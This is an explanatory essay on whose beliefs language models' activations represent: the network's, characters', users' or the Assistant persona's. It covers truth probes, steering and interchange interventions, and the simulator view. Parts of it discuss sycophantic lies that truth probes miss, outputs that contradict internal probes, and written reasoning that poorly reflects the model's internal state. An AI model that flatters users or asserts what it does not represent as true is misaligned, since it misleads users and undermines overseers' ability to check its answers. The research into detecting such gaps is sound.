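# Whose Beliefs Language Models Represent: The Network's Own and Those of Speakers, Characters and Users

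## What it means to ask whose belief a model represents

A language model, the kind of program behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, predicts how a text continues. At its core is a neural network, a very large system of simple calculations that produces many intermediate numbers as it processes a text. Researchers can record these numbers and have found that they carry information about whether a statement is true. The numbers also carry information about what a character in a story believes, which makes the first finding harder to interpret. Numbers that seem to mark a statement as true may reflect what the author, a character or the person typing believes. They may also reflect what the network itself believes, if a network believes anything at all.

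The difference matters when checking a model's answers against its internals, because a reading that follows the user's opinion will not show that an assistant is flattering the user.

### The cup

Take an invented case. A blue cup stands on a kitchen table. Anna sees it there and goes out, and while she is away her brother paints it red. Nobody tells her, so she still believes that it is blue. A user gives this story to a language model and then insists, for no good reason, that the cup is green. Since a cup of one colour cannot be another, each standpoint settles the label of every sentence about the colour:

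| Sentence | The story's facts | Anna's belief | The user's claim |
|---|---|---|---|
| The cup is blue | false | true | false |
| The cup is red | true | false | false |
| The cup is green | false | false | true |

"The cup is blue" is a conflict case for the facts and Anna's belief because they give it different labels, so a method that reads the facts and a method that reads Anna's belief must return different verdicts. The sentence can't distinguish the facts from the user's claim, because both make it false. Either "The cup is red" or "The cup is green" would distinguish them.

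None of the columns is labelled as the network's own belief. The obvious candidate is the column of facts. Zhu, Zhang and Wang (2024) label test sentences once by a story's facts and once by its main character's belief, and they treat the standpoint of the facts as the model's own. One reason to do so is that the network has processed the whole story, including the painting, and a well-informed reader would conclude that the cup is red. But a reader can follow a story without believing it, and the network may only track what the story establishes. Its internal state might also shift towards green after the user insists on that colour. It is also possible that the network has no belief of its own to record in a fourth column.

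Some of the confusion comes from the phrase "the model represents this as true", which people use for at least five different things.

1. True in the world. The network's internal numbers separate statements that fit reality, such as "Paris is in France", from statements that do not. Anna's cup does not exist, so in this sense the table has nothing to offer.
2. True in the text. The story makes the cup red. Another story could put Paris in Japan, and a statement could then be true in the text and false in the world.
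3. Believed by a character. Anna takes the cup to be blue, and the network needs that information to predict what she will do next.
4. Believed by the user. The user presumably takes the cup to be green, although the only evidence is what the user typed, and people do sometimes test a chatbot by telling it things they know to be wrong.
5. Asserted by the persona now speaking. A persona is a character that the model speaks as, such as a pirate or the helpful assistant of a chat product. A model playing Anna should call the cup blue. An assistant eager to please might call it green. Assertion and belief can come apart here too, since a persona may lie.

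A *speaker-relative belief*, or attributed belief, is a state that encodes what some speaker (a character, author, user or persona) takes to be true. A *model-relative belief*, or the network's own belief, is a state by which the network itself takes something to be true, if it has such states. The *frame* of a question is the standpoint under which somebody asks it. Suppose a cup is red but Anna thinks it is blue. A competent model answers "red" to "What colour is the cup?" and "blue" to "What colour does Anna think the cup is?" These answers show that the model can use both frames, but they don't show whether either frame is its own.

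### What happens inside the network

A network works on numbers, so software first cuts the text into *tokens*, which are words or pieces of words, and looks up a list of numbers for each. Such a list is a vector, and in the models that researchers study most it has several thousand entries. The vectors then pass through a stack of *layers*, often several dozen of them. Rai, Zhou and colleagues (2024), in *A Practical Review of Mechanistic Interpretability for Transformer-Based Language Models*, write the work of one layer as a sum:

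vector after the layer = vector before it + attention output + feed-forward output

The feed-forward part transforms the vector at each position separately. The attention part moves information between positions, using many *attention heads* that work in parallel. At each position, a head calculates a weight for every token up to and including the current one, then brings in information from those tokens in proportion to their weights. In "Her brother painted the cup red. The cup is now", a head at the last word might bring in information from "red". After the final layer, the network converts the vector at the last position into a probability for every token in its vocabulary. Software picks one token, appends it to the text, and the process repeats. What people call answering or agreeing in a language model is a series of these predictions.

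The network's *activations* are the numbers it computes at each layer and position. Training sets its *weights*, the strengths of the connections between its parts, and they then stay the same for every text. Anna's story is new, so the weights hold nothing about her cup, and any record of its colour must be in the activations. The weights already hold the fact that Paris is in France, which affects the activations when a text mentions Paris. A study of the network's beliefs may therefore be about lasting knowledge or about what the network has just read in the current text, and the two may work differently.

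Training happens in stages. In *pretraining*, as the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes it, developers run billions or trillions of examples through the network over weeks or months, and an algorithm adjusts the weights when predictions are wrong. The result is a *base model*, which continues any text it is given. Much of the training text comes from people who are mistaken, lying or making things up, and a network that predicts them well needs information about what each of them believes. *The Persona Selection Model* (Marks, Lindsey and Olah, 2026) gives the example of a story in which Linda asks David for a job reference without knowing that he wants the same job. To continue the story sensibly, a model has to separate what David knows from what Linda knows, and both from what the implied author is trying to do. Pretraining therefore more or less requires a network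 to represent attributed beliefs, so we should expect to find them in its activations.

In *post-training*, developers refine the base model for use. For a chatbot, they feed it dialogues between a user and an "Assistant" and adjust the weights to make helpful and accurate replies more likely. Marks and colleagues stress that the Assistant is a character in a dialogue, distinct from the network that produces its lines. *Synthetic Persona Pretraining* (2026) gives "persona" a more exact meaning, defining it by what stays constant across one speaker's documents, such as traits, values and style. Under either usage, if the Assistant calls the cup red, that is a fact about a character, which leaves open whether it is also a fact about the network.

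### Reading activations with a probe

To read information off the activations, researchers use *probes*. A probe is a small classifier, separate from the network, that takes the activations at some layer and position and returns a probability that the text has a certain property. Most are linear, a kind that *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (2026) traces to work by Alain and Bengio in 2016. A linear probe multiplies each activation by a weight, adds up the products and a constant, and squeezes the total into the range between 0 and 1:

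p = σ(w · x + b), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z))

Here x is the vector of activations, w is the vector of the probe's weights, and b is a constant. The dot in w · x means multiplying the vectors entry by entry and summing the results. The logistic function σ returns 0.5 when the total is zero, and approaches 1 as the total grows and 0 as it falls. To build a truth probe, a researcher collects statements with known labels, runs them through the network, records the activations, and uses logistic regression to adjust w and b until the probabilities fit the labels. The network does not change. The researcher then tests the probe on statements not used in the fitting, and its accuracy is the share it classifies correctly.

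The vector w is a direction in the space of possible activations, and w · x measures how far an activation x lies along it. If the activations for true and false statements separate along w, researchers call it a *truth direction*.

A simpler method finds a direction without any fitting. Average the activations of the true statements, average those of the false ones, and subtract:

θ = μ⁺ − μ⁻

Replacing w with θ gives a *difference-in-means* probe, which Marks and Tegmark (2023) call a mass-mean probe in *The Geometry of Truth*. The two methods can disagree, as the invented numbers below show for a network with only two activations. The last two columns give each probe's probability of "true".

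| Statement | Label | Activations | Logistic probe | Difference in means |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Snow is white | true | (1, −1) | 0.88 | 0.98 |
| Paris is in France | true | (3, 1) | 0.88 | over 0.99 |
| Snow is black | false | (−3, −1) | 0.12 | under 0.01 |
| Paris is in Japan | false | (−1, 1) | 0.12 | 0.02 |
| The cup is blue | none given | (1, 2) | 0.27 | 0.98 |

The true statements average (2, 0) and the false ones (−2, 0), so θ = (4, 0). Logistic regression, if it runs long enough, converges to the direction w = (1, −1), which leaves the widest gap between the true and the false statements. With b = 0 for both probes, "Snow is white" gets a logistic total of 1 × 1 + (−1) × (−1) = 2, and σ(2) is about 0.88. Both probes label all four training statements correctly, but they disagree about the cup. The logistic total is 1 − 2 = −1, which gives 0.27, so that probe labels the statement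 false. The difference-in-means total is 4 × 1 = 4, which gives 0.98, so that probe labels it true.

The reason is that the example mixes truth with subject matter. Going from a false statement to a true one about the same thing adds 4 to the first activation and nothing to the second, while going from snow to Paris adds 2 to both. The difference in means recovers what truth adds. The logistic probe finds a direction unaffected by the change of subject, which sorts the statements more cleanly but is not the direction in which truth moves the activations. Marks and Tegmark therefore prefer the difference in means when the aim is to locate a truth direction. *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (2026) says in favor of logistic regression that it learns from every training example and can separate the classes better where their averages do not separate them well.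 If the cup's high second activation comes from the same kind of shift in subject, the logistic verdict is right. If it comes from something else, we can't tell which verdict is right, even with a perfect score on snow and Paris. That score also doesn't show whose belief either probe reads, since Anna and the user presumably agree with everyone else about snow.

### Changing activations to see what they do

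*On the Mechanistic Interpretability of Neural Networks for Causality in Bio-statistics* (2025) points out a further limit of probing, which is that a probe can show that information is present in the activations without showing that the network uses it. To find out what the network uses, researchers change the activations and see how the output changes.

In *steering*, researchers add a chosen direction to the activations while the network is running. The usual method, which *Interpretability without actionability* (2026) follows, is to multiply a direction d by a strength α and add α · d at one layer. Suppose a model is given "Snow is black. This statement is" and continues with "false". If adding a truth direction changes the continuation to "true", then moving along that direction affects the model's output. The two-number network shows why the choice of direction matters. Adding θ =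 (4, 0) to the activations of "Snow is black" gives (1, −1), which are the activations of "Snow is white". Moving along the logistic arrow by (2, −2) gives (−1, −3). This scores just as high on the logistic probe, at 0.88, but no statement in the table produces activations like these, and we can't tell how later layers would process them. A steered output may therefore reflect a change to a belief-like state, or merely a push that the network would never receive from ordinary text.

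An *interchange intervention* uses activations from a real run of the network instead of made-up ones. *Causal Abstraction* (Geiger, Ibeling and colleagues, 2023) defines it using two inputs, a base and a source. The network processes the base, but some of its internal values are set to those it would have had on the source. For example, the base could be Anna's story, and the source the same story except that the cup was yellow when she saw it. The researcher runs the network on the source, saves the activations at some layer and position, and copies them over the corresponding activations in the run on the base. The later layers then compute from the copied activations. If the answer to "What colour does Anna think the cup is?" changes from blue to yellow while the answer to "What colour is the cup?" remains red, the copied activations control the model's answers about Anna's belief but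 not its answers about the facts. Many papers call this activation patching, though some also use that name for other interventions.

All these methods need access to the model's activations. Developers have this access for their own models, and *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* covers probes for Google's closed model Gemini. Outside researchers mostly have to work with open models, whose weights anyone can download. Almost all the evidence from activations about whose belief a model represents comes from open models with at most about 70 billion weights, and it may not apply to the strongest closed models.

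### Four answers

One answer to the question of the cup is that the network's own belief is a single internal state, which a good enough probe could find and which would represent the cup as red whatever Anna or the user thinks. People who see the network as a simulator of speakers disagree. On their view, beliefs belong to the characters, including the Assistant, and the network is not the kind of thing that can have a belief about the cup. A more sceptical answer is that no internal state of the network plays the role required for it to count as the network's own belief, however well a probe can read it. The remaining answer starts from theories of how people pretend and how they keep track of what others believe. On this approach, a belief is one's own because it guides one's inferences and actions by default. The beliefs one attributes to others don't do this, because the mind keeps them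 separate.

The answers differ on what a probe's accuracy shows, and on whether a network that stores Anna's belief separately from the facts has a view of its own. They also differ on cases that researchers can set up. If the model is asked to speak as Anna, the truth reading for "The cup is blue" may stay at false or switch to true along with the role. If the user keeps insisting until the model answers "green", its activations may or may not still mark the cup as red. If they do, that could be the network's belief or only its record of the story.

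## The view that one internal state is the network's own belief

On this view, the state that marks Anna's cup as red counts as the network's own belief because it plays the same role that beliefs play in people. It changes with the evidence, and what the network writes depends on it. The view does not require that the network be conscious or want anything.

*Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs* (Herrmann and Levinstein, 2024) rejects the objection that a language model cannot believe anything because it only predicts the next token. It argues that this confuses a system's goal with the means of reaching it. Evolution selected humans for reproduction, and humans still track the truth in many matters as a by-product. Learning to predict text may also lead a network to track the truth, since a network that marks "Paris is in France" as true can use that mark when it continues a travel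 guide, an exam answer or a quarrel about geography. Economy is also a reason to expect a single mark rather than one for each speaker. Anna, her brother and a dealer who lies about the cup all talk about one kitchen with one cup in it. A network could store the state of the kitchen once and work out how each speaker's account differs from it.

Whether networks do this is an empirical question, and Herrmann and Levinstein accept that the answer may be no. They want to look inside the network because the usual ways of eliciting beliefs fail. To find out whether a person thinks rain is more likely than snow, we can offer them a choice between a dollar if it rains and a dollar if it snows. This doesn't work with a model, because it can't receive the dollar. But researchers can read and change every number in a model, which nobody can do with a brain.

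### A direction for truth

The best-known experiments supporting the view are by Marks and Tegmark, who wanted a way to tell whether a model believes a statement. They kept the statements simple so that a failure would not just reflect the model's ignorance. Some statements place a city in a country, some translate a Spanish word, and some compare two numbers. Others add "not" or join two statements with "and" or "or". The final version of the study covers three open models from Meta's LLaMA-2 family, with 7, 13 and 70 billion weights.

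Marks and Tegmark first used an interchange intervention to find where in the network to look. The prompt gave two statements about cities, labelled TRUE and FALSE, followed by "The city of Chicago is in Canada. This statement is:". They ran the model on the same prompt with Toronto in place of Chicago, then copied activations from that run into the Chicago run, one layer and position at a time. In the 13-billion-parameter model, copying pushed the answer towards TRUE at three places. Copying at the city's name in effect swaps the city, and at the last word the answer is more or less fixed. The interesting place is between these two, at the end of the statement and its full stop, where the activations seem to encode a judgement of whether the whole sentence is true.

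There, true and false statements about one topic separate along a line, and the separation carries over to other topics. Probes that Marks and Tegmark trained only on number comparisons, such as "Sixty-one is larger than seventy-four," correctly classified over 95% of the Spanish translations in the two larger models. A false comparison and a wrong translation have little in common except that both are false.

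They are also both unlikely text, and a network trained to predict text surely has information about likelihood. Marks and Tegmark could test whether their truth probes pick up only likelihood, because false statements are sometimes likely text. After "The city of Paris is not in", the 70-billion-parameter model gives France the highest probability of any country. Truth and probability have a correlation of −0.63 for these negated statements, against 0.85 for the plain statements about cities. Marks and Tegmark also trained probes on text without factual content, labelled by whether it ended in a likely or an unlikely token. These probes did worse than chance at separating true from false statements on some of the sets where truth and probability diverge, so the truth probes must pick up something besides likelihood.

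The final experiment steered the models. Marks and Tegmark added the truth direction at the end of false statements about Spanish words and asked the model for a label. Write D for the probability of TRUE minus the probability of FALSE, averaged over many statements. They measured the effect as

effect = (D of steered false statements − D of false statements) / (D of true statements − D of false statements)

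An effect of 0 means steering changed nothing, and an effect of 1 means the model labels false statements TRUE as confidently as it does true ones. For example, if D is −0.6 for false statements and 0.6 for true ones, and steering raises D for the false ones to 0.42, the effect is 1.02 / 1.2 = 0.85. The same measure works in reverse when the direction is subtracted from true statements.

| Source of the direction | 13B, false to true | 13B, true to false | 70B, false to true | 70B, true to false |
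|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cities, logistic regression | 0.13 | 0.19 | 0.55 | 0.99 |
| Cities, difference in means | 0.77 | 0.90 | 0.58 | 0.89 |
| Cities and their negations, difference in means | 0.85 | 0.97 | 0.81 | 0.95 |
| Likely and unlikely text, difference in means | 0.70 | 0.54 | 0.68 | 0.27 |

A direction derived from statements about cities can thus make a model treat wrong translations from Spanish as true, which is hard to explain if the direction concerns only cities. The bottom row complicates this interpretation, because a direction derived from text without factual content also has a large effect. Truth and probability correlate at 0.95 for the Spanish statements, so a push towards "likely" may look like a push towards "true". Marks and Tegmark suggest this explanation but list the result among their open questions. The better evidence for a truth direction is how much larger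 the effect is in the third row than in the fourth.

The directions found from different sets of statements sometimes differ. In the 13-billion model, the direction for statements about cities is nearly perpendicular to the one for their negations, and the directions for "larger than" and "smaller than" statements are opposite. In the first version of their paper, Marks and Tegmark consider three explanations. The network might have no truth direction, only features that happen to correlate with truth. It might have a different truth direction for each kind of statement. Or it might have a single truth direction, which a probe picks up along with other features whose correlation with truth varies between sets. They favour the third explanation.

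Later work supports them on negation. Bürger and colleagues reported in 2024, as *Understanding Large Language Models* (2026) recounts, that a linear classifier reached 94% accuracy on unambiguous truths and lies from layer 12 of Llama-3-8B. They also found, in the summary of *The Truth Was Never Gone* (2026), that a direction learned from affirmative statements alone mixes two things: a general truth direction, and a direction whose sign depends on whether the statement contains a negation. Write g for the general direction and s for the one that flips. Going from false to true then moves the activations by g + s in affirmative statements and by g − s in negated ones. To see how far these agree, multiply them:

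(g + s) · (g − s) = g · g − s · s

If g and s are equally long, the product is zero, so the two movements are perpendicular and a probe for one gives no information about the other. If s is longer, the product is negative, and a probe for affirmative statements gets negated ones backwards. Averaging over both kinds of statement cancels s and leaves g. Two apparent truth directions can therefore be a single truth direction plus a component that reverses when a statement is negated. However, *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis* (2026) found that in Llama-3.3-70B, probes for plain factual truth miss sycophantic lies.

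### Four standards for a belief-like state

A direction of this kind might still not count as a belief. Herrmann and Levinstein propose four standards for calling an internal state belief-like, each of which a state can meet to some degree.

*Accuracy* requires the readings to be mostly right about matters on which the model should have true beliefs, because true beliefs ought to explain why the model performs well. If a state is usually wrong and performance does not suffer, calling it a belief does not help explain that performance. The probes for likely text fail this requirement because they score below chance when true statements are no longer the likely ones. The requirement also means that tests should use statements like "Paris is in France" rather than "Keynesian economics is broadly correct", since nobody can say which reading of the latter would be right.

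*Coherence* requires the readings to fit together. If a probe gives "Paris is in France" a probability of 0.9, it should give "Paris is not in France" about 0.1, and a paraphrase should get the same value as the original. The readings must also fit together for combinations, such as two statements joined by "and". Herrmann and Levinstein had shown a clear failure of coherence in an earlier paper, *Still No Lie Detector for Language Models* (2023), by adding negated sentences to the test statements for probes that Azaria and Mitchell had developed. On a set of common facts, accuracy fell from over 80% to between 40% and 60%, even after the probes had some training on other negated sentences. If a probe marks both "Penguins can fly" and "Penguins cannot fly" as false, we cannot use it to learn what the network takes to be true about penguins.

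*Uniformity* requires that one way of decoding work across subjects. The idea of one internal state depends more on this standard than on the other three. The 13-billion-parameter model fails it for comparisons of numbers, where the direction for "larger than" points the opposite way from the direction for "smaller than". Herrmann and Levinstein count a flipped direction as a different way of decoding, even when it lies along the same line. They regard uniformity as a practical requirement that depends on the tools researchers have, so a better method might find uniformity where a linear probe does not. They say a network that tracked truth separately for each subject would still have beliefs in some sense, but no single belief-like state.

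*Use* requires the network to draw on the state, in a role appropriate for belief, when it produces its output. The logistic probe for cities fails this requirement in the 13-billion-parameter model. It is about as accurate on the Spanish statements as the difference-in-means probe, but steering along its direction has effects of only 0.13 and 0.19. Herrmann and Levinstein also imagine a more demanding test, in which a model must choose an umbrella, a newspaper or an apple for a walk in the rain. If researchers push its state for "umbrellas help keep people dry" towards false and it then recommends the newspaper, the state has guided practical reasoning as well as a label. Such tests are hard to design because we rarely know what else the network is computing, and the same belief can lead to different outputs. An honest adviser and a swindler, for example, can both rely on the same true belief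 and say different things.

No single standard is enough to identify a belief. Azaria and Mitchell trained probes for accuracy, but the probes failed on sentences containing "not". Burns and colleagues searched for coherent directions without labels, and their method was also fragile. *Functional Emotion Without Character* (2026) restates the diagnosis that too many structures other than belief are coherent. It also applies the four standards to emotion-like states in language models and finds that accuracy has no direct counterpart there. So the standards are more specific to belief than a general test of whether a network represents something.

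Mendozza and Søgaard (2026) report the most direct test of models against all four criteria in *LLM Beliefs Are in Their Heads*. They trained linear probes on two kinds of activations: the main vector that passes from layer to layer, and the output of single attention heads. Large models showed strong sensitivity to truth, which supports accuracy. Steering along the probes' directions reliably changed later behaviour, which supports use. When the training data were diverse, the truth directions were consistent across domains, as uniformity requires. The results were especially encouraging for single heads.

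Coherence was only moderate across the models. Mendozza and Søgaard measured it with calibrated probes, whose probabilities match how often the probe is right, and by training probes on one dataset and testing them on another. Calibration matters because the laws of probability apply to degrees of belief, and a raw probe score need not be one. A probe is incoherent if, for example, it gives a statement 0.9 and its negation 0.4, since the two should add up to 1. The geometry of negation could produce such errors, because any remnant of the direction s in a probe raises the reading for some sentences and lowers it for others. This explanation is a conjecture, but it would fit the good result for uniformity, since varied training data can align the directions for many subjects without removing every effect of wording.

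A moderate score does not refute the view, because people's beliefs are not fully coherent either, and Herrmann and Levinstein require only enough coherence to make talk of belief useful. Mendozza and Søgaard conclude that their results support the claim that models have beliefs under some philosophical accounts, such as minimal functionalism. Functionalists define a mental state by what it does. None of these measurements will persuade someone who thinks that belief requires consciousness or a body.

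### When a probe is right and the output is wrong

Another argument for the view rests on cases where a model's internal state and its output disagree. Several studies have found that a probe on a model's activations answers questions slightly more accurately than the model's output does. Whatever the probe gets right must come from the activations, so some researchers concluded that the network knows more than it says, and even that it lies. If so, the output would be what a speaker asserts, and the internal state would be what the network believes.

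In *Cognitive Dissonance*, Liu, Casper and colleagues (2023) examined this inference in two older open models, GPT2-XL and GPT-J. For the output, they measured the probability the model gave each of two possible answers. For the probe, they trained a linear classifier on the last layer to tell correct answers from incorrect ones. The table gives the percentage of correct answers.

| Dataset | GPT2-XL, output | GPT2-XL, probe | GPT-J, output | GPT-J, probe |
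|---|---|---|---|---|
| BoolQ (yes–no questions from web searches) | 61.8 | 62.9 | 61.8 | 62.5 |
| SciQ (science exam questions) | 76.1 | 78.8 | 84.1 | 88.6 |
| CREAK (true and false factual claims) | 51.1 | 63.5 | 50.4 | 71.0 |

The probe is more accurate than the output on average in every comparison, but the average doesn't show why. Liu and colleagues separate three causes, illustrated here with their example question, "Is Sting a police officer?", and invented percentages. In *confabulation*, the output gives "yes" a 95% probability, while the probe gives "no" only 55%. The probe is right, but hardly better than a guess, and the main fault is the output's misplaced confidence. In *heterogeneity*, the probe does better on some kinds of question, perhaps those about musicians, and the output does better on others, perhaps those about rivers, but there are more questions of the kind that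 favors the probe. Only in what they call *"deception"* does the output give "yes" 95% while the probe gives "no" 95%. The quotation marks are theirs. They consider this pattern necessary but not sufficient for believing one thing and choosing to say another.

The third pattern, confident contradiction between the output and the probe, was rare. It hardly occurred on BoolQ or SciQ, where the output was right and the probe wrong nearly as often as the reverse. CREAK had a substantial number of confident contradictions, but the probe also made many errors there. The models' outputs on CREAK were barely better than chance, and Liu and colleagues think a better prompt would probably have changed the results.

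Much of the probe's advantage over the output came from calibration. The probe had seen many labelled examples of the task, whereas the model had to answer without any. Casper, presenting *Cognitive Dissonance* in a talk, said that the output beats the probe once the model has trained on the task too. The paper's figures support this on two of the three datasets. After training, GPT2-XL's output was 6.9 percentage points ahead of the probe on SciQ and 4.0 ahead on CREAK, but 1.7 behind on BoolQ. The probe also lacked information that the output had. A weighted average of the two was more accurate than the probe alone in four of six cases, and raised GPT-J's score on SciQ from 88.6% to 90.5%. This suggests that the model has two partly separate routes to an answer, rather than a hidden store of truth that the output suppresses.

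Both models are small by current standards, and neither is a chatbot trained to please its users. Liu and colleagues expected that later models might behave in more complicated ways, so their results do not rule out hidden beliefs in an assistant. But the results do show that a few points of extra accuracy are not enough to infer such beliefs.

A newer form of the argument concerns models that write out their reasoning before they answer. *Reasoning Theater* (2026) trained probes to predict the final answer from activations during the reasoning. It tested DeepSeek-R1, which is much larger than the models of up to 70 billion weights used in most of this research, and GPT-OSS, an open model from OpenAI. Linear probes performed near chance, but probes that pool activations from many word positions succeeded in the second half of DeepSeek-R1's layers and the last three quarters of GPT-OSS's.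 If a probe can predict the answer before the written reasoning settles on one, the written reasoning is a poor guide to the state of the network. But the probes were trained to predict the answer that the model would eventually give, so they could succeed by detecting what a speaker is about to assert rather than what the network believes.

A probe's mistakes are better evidence of belief than its successes. *When Do LLMs Admit Their Mistakes?* (2025) studies retraction, where a model takes back an answer it has just given. A probe's reading of whether the model takes the answer to be correct correlates with retraction, even where the reading disagrees with the facts. If the probe had merely learned the right answers from its labels, we would not expect its errors to match the model's behaviour. Steering the internal state towards "correct" suppresses retraction. Steering it towards "incorrect"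 strongly promotes retraction, first by making the model more likely to continue with checkable details, such as a person's birthplace, and then by increasing its attention to the answer it gave. This is close to the role that Herrmann and Levinstein's use condition requires, and it allows for false beliefs. The results leave open whether the state belongs to the network or to the Assistant, the character whose answer is under review.

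### The missing standard of ownership

A state can meet all four standards and still encode somebody else's belief. Suppose a direction in the network encodes what Anna takes to be true. Anna is wrong about the colour of a cup but right about snow, Paris and almost everything else in a typical test set, so the direction gives one wrong reading among thousands of right ones. Her beliefs are consistent and cover many subjects. Steering along the direction also changes what the model writes about her, so that she looks for a red cup instead of a blue one.

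Herrmann and Levinstein point out that test sets have to consist of settled claims, and that on such claims truth coincides with properties like "true and believed by most Westerners". Marks and Tegmark admit that the statements in their datasets cannot distinguish truth from what is commonly believed. Requiring coherence does not exclude these alternatives either, since whatever is true in some imagined world is also coherent. Herrmann and Levinstein look to their other standards, including whether the network uses the representation, to rule out more of these alternatives. But a representation of what most Westerners believe is also very useful for predicting human writing.

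A defender can reply that the fourth standard requires a role *appropriate for belief*, and that the state for Anna's belief does not play the role of the network's own belief because it guides only predictions about Anna. This seems right, but the existing tests do not check for this difference. In Marks and Tegmark's steering experiment, the prompt contains example statements labeled according to the facts, which leads the model to label the next statement the same way. If the examples were labeled according to Anna's beliefs, the model would presumably label the next statement by her beliefs too, and steering the state for Anna's belief would then pass the same test.

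A fifth standard, of ownership, would have to specify what this role is and how to detect it. It would first need conflict cases for every speaker in the text. After Anna's story, a reading of the network's own belief should differ from readings of her belief and the user's. But the standard should allow for errors, as the work on retraction does, and not require the reading to always match the facts. A network that failed to process the sentence about the painting might itself believe the cup is blue, and would then agree with Anna by accident.

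The reading should also change with the evidence, not with the speaker. It should change to yellow if the brother repaints the cup yellow, but stay the same if the model is merely asked to speak as Anna or as a liar. Experiments in which truth readings shift during role-play therefore count against the view that the state is the network's own belief, unless something other than the role explains the shift. Herrmann and Levinstein leave open whether a model's beliefs must change over time in any particular pattern, but the network's own beliefs seem to require at least this one.

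Finally, the state should guide the model by default. Researchers could test this by changing the network's own belief and its representation of Anna's belief separately. If they change the network's own belief about the cup from red to yellow, the change should affect everything that depends on the actual colour, including the paint on the brother's brush, what Anna will see when she comes home and what a liar must avoid saying. The model should still represent Anna as currently believing the cup is blue. If they instead change the state for Anna's belief to yellow, only the predictions about Anna should change. These results would not distinguish a belief from a good record of the story, because the cup exists only in the story. Telling them apart requires stories that contradict the world. If a story puts Paris in Japan, the network's own belief is the state that still represents Paris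 as being in France and determines the model's answers again once the story is over.

Of the speakers whose beliefs the state might represent, the Assistant is the hardest to rule out. On ordinary questions of fact, a well-informed Assistant and the network would have the same beliefs, and training the model to answer accurately strengthens this match. A test to distinguish them would need an Assistant that is sincerely mistaken, such as one whose instructions place it in 1990, when astronomers still counted Pluto as a planet. Getting the Assistant to lie would not be enough, because it could still know the truth while lying.

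## The view that every belief belongs to a simulated speaker

People who see a language model as a simulator of speakers think the network has no beliefs of its own to distinguish from the Assistant's. On their view, the Assistant believes Anna's cup is red, in whatever sense a character can believe something, and Anna believes it is blue. The network generates what both of them say but has no belief about the cup.

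The idea starts from pretraining, in which a network learns to continue texts by people who believe different things. *Language Models as Agent Models* (Andreas, 2022) gives an example from GPT-3, an early OpenAI model. In the prompt, Pat watches someone drop a bowling ball and a leaf in a vacuum chamber. If Pat is a physicist, the model writes that Pat expects them to fall at the same rate. If Pat has never seen the demonstration, the model writes that Pat expects the ball to land first, and adds that this expectation is incorrect.

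The two views explain the correction differently. Someone who thinks the network has beliefs would say that the correction expresses the network's own belief about falling objects. Someone who thinks every belief belongs to a simulated speaker would attribute the correction to the narrator, since a person who writes about vacuum chambers probably knows what happens in them.

### An encyclopedia whose authors disagree

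Andreas uses a simple experiment to show how a network can come to model authors. An imaginary encyclopedia draws on two sets of propositions, A and B. A-type authors believe everything in A, B-type authors believe everything in B, and O-type authors believe everything in both, contradictions included. Each type writes a third of the articles. Each article has one author and lists ten propositions that the author believes, without naming the author's type. Andreas trained a small LSTM, an older kind of network, on 10,000 of these articles.

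To see what a perfect predictor would do, suppose that A and B are equally large and do not overlap, and that authors pick their propositions at random. An O-type author has twice as many propositions to choose from as an A-type author, and so picks any particular one half as often. If an article has opened with k propositions (one or more), all from A, then

P(A-type author) = 2^k / (2^k + 1)

The rest of the probability goes to an O-type author, who takes the next proposition from B half the time.

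| Propositions so far, all from A | P(A-type) | P(O-type) | P(next one is from B) |
|---|---|---|---|
| none | 0.33 | 0.33 | 0.50 |
| 1 | 0.67 | 0.33 | 0.17 |
| 2 | 0.80 | 0.20 | 0.10 |
| 5 | 0.97 | 0.03 | 0.02 |

Training rewards a predictor for getting the last column right, which it can't do without keeping track of the author. Even a perfect predictor sometimes mistakes the author's type, because one O-type author in 16 happens to take the first five propositions from a single set. Its accuracy after five propositions is therefore at most 1 − 1/48, or about 98%. Andreas trained a linear probe to read the author's type from the activations at the fifth token, and the probe was right 98% of the time. If each token stands for one proposition, the network had kept nearly everything the text reveals about its author.

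The network also used this information. When Andreas started it from the average activations of A-type articles, it produced A-type propositions 89% of the time. Without that starting point, 31% of its articles fitted an A-type author, 33% a B-type author, and 36% only an O-type author. Andreas concludes that the network as a whole is not an agent with something to communicate, because it doesn't present a consistent picture of its world from one article to the next. The same applies to models trained on real authors who contradict each other. Andreas writes that beliefs in such a model "exist only for individual agents being modeled in context".

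The experiment shows that a network can represent authors' beliefs without having any of its own, but the toy world makes this conclusion easier to reach than it should be. Nothing in that world makes A or B true, and its authors never check propositions against anything, so a network would gain nothing by tracking the truth. Real authors share a world, and most of them write that Paris is in France because that is true.

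For real text, Andreas uses a standard scheme from philosophy and computer science in which beliefs B and desires D lead to an intention I, and the intention leads to an utterance U:

(B, D) ~ p_agent
I ~ p_intention(· | B, D)
U ~ p_utterance(· | I)

The sign ~ means "drawn at random from", and the bar means "given". The training data contain only the utterances. A network can predict them better if its activations recover some of what produced them, and Andreas claims that current models sometimes do this, approximately and partially. In this scheme, a belief is roughly the part of an agent's state that carries a lot of information about what the agent has observed. For example, Anna has observed a blue cup but missed the painting.

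The same definition could be applied to the network. Its activations carry a lot of information about the text it has processed, including the sentence about the painting. If the network counted as an agent and the text as its observations, its record of a red cup would be a belief. So the definition alone doesn't rule out beliefs in the network, and the argument also relies on the claim that the network is not an agent.

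Better evidence that real models adapt their answers to a speaker comes from TruthfulQA, a set of questions to which the most common answer on the internet is wrong. Lin and colleagues, whose results Andreas recounts, found that about 38% of a model's answers were truthful after a neutral introduction. This rose to 58% when the introduction attributed the answers to a careful Professor Smith, and fell below 20% when it was filled with conspiracy theories. The introductions contained no information about the questions, and the model's weights stayed the same, so the network must have contained the information behind Professor Smith's correct answers even while it was giving the conspiracy theorist's wrong ones.

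### Role-play and the Assistant

*Role-Play with Large Language Models* (Shanahan, McDonell and Reynolds, 2023) applies the idea to chatbots. It calls the characters *simulacra*, and the base model together with the software that samples its words the *simulator*. According to the paper, the simulator has no "beliefs, preferences, or goals of its own, not even simulated versions". A simulacrum can appear to have beliefs, to the extent that the role-play is convincing. This claim about characters is weaker than it may sound, since we can say that Hamlet believes his uncle murdered his father even if nobody in the theatre believes it.

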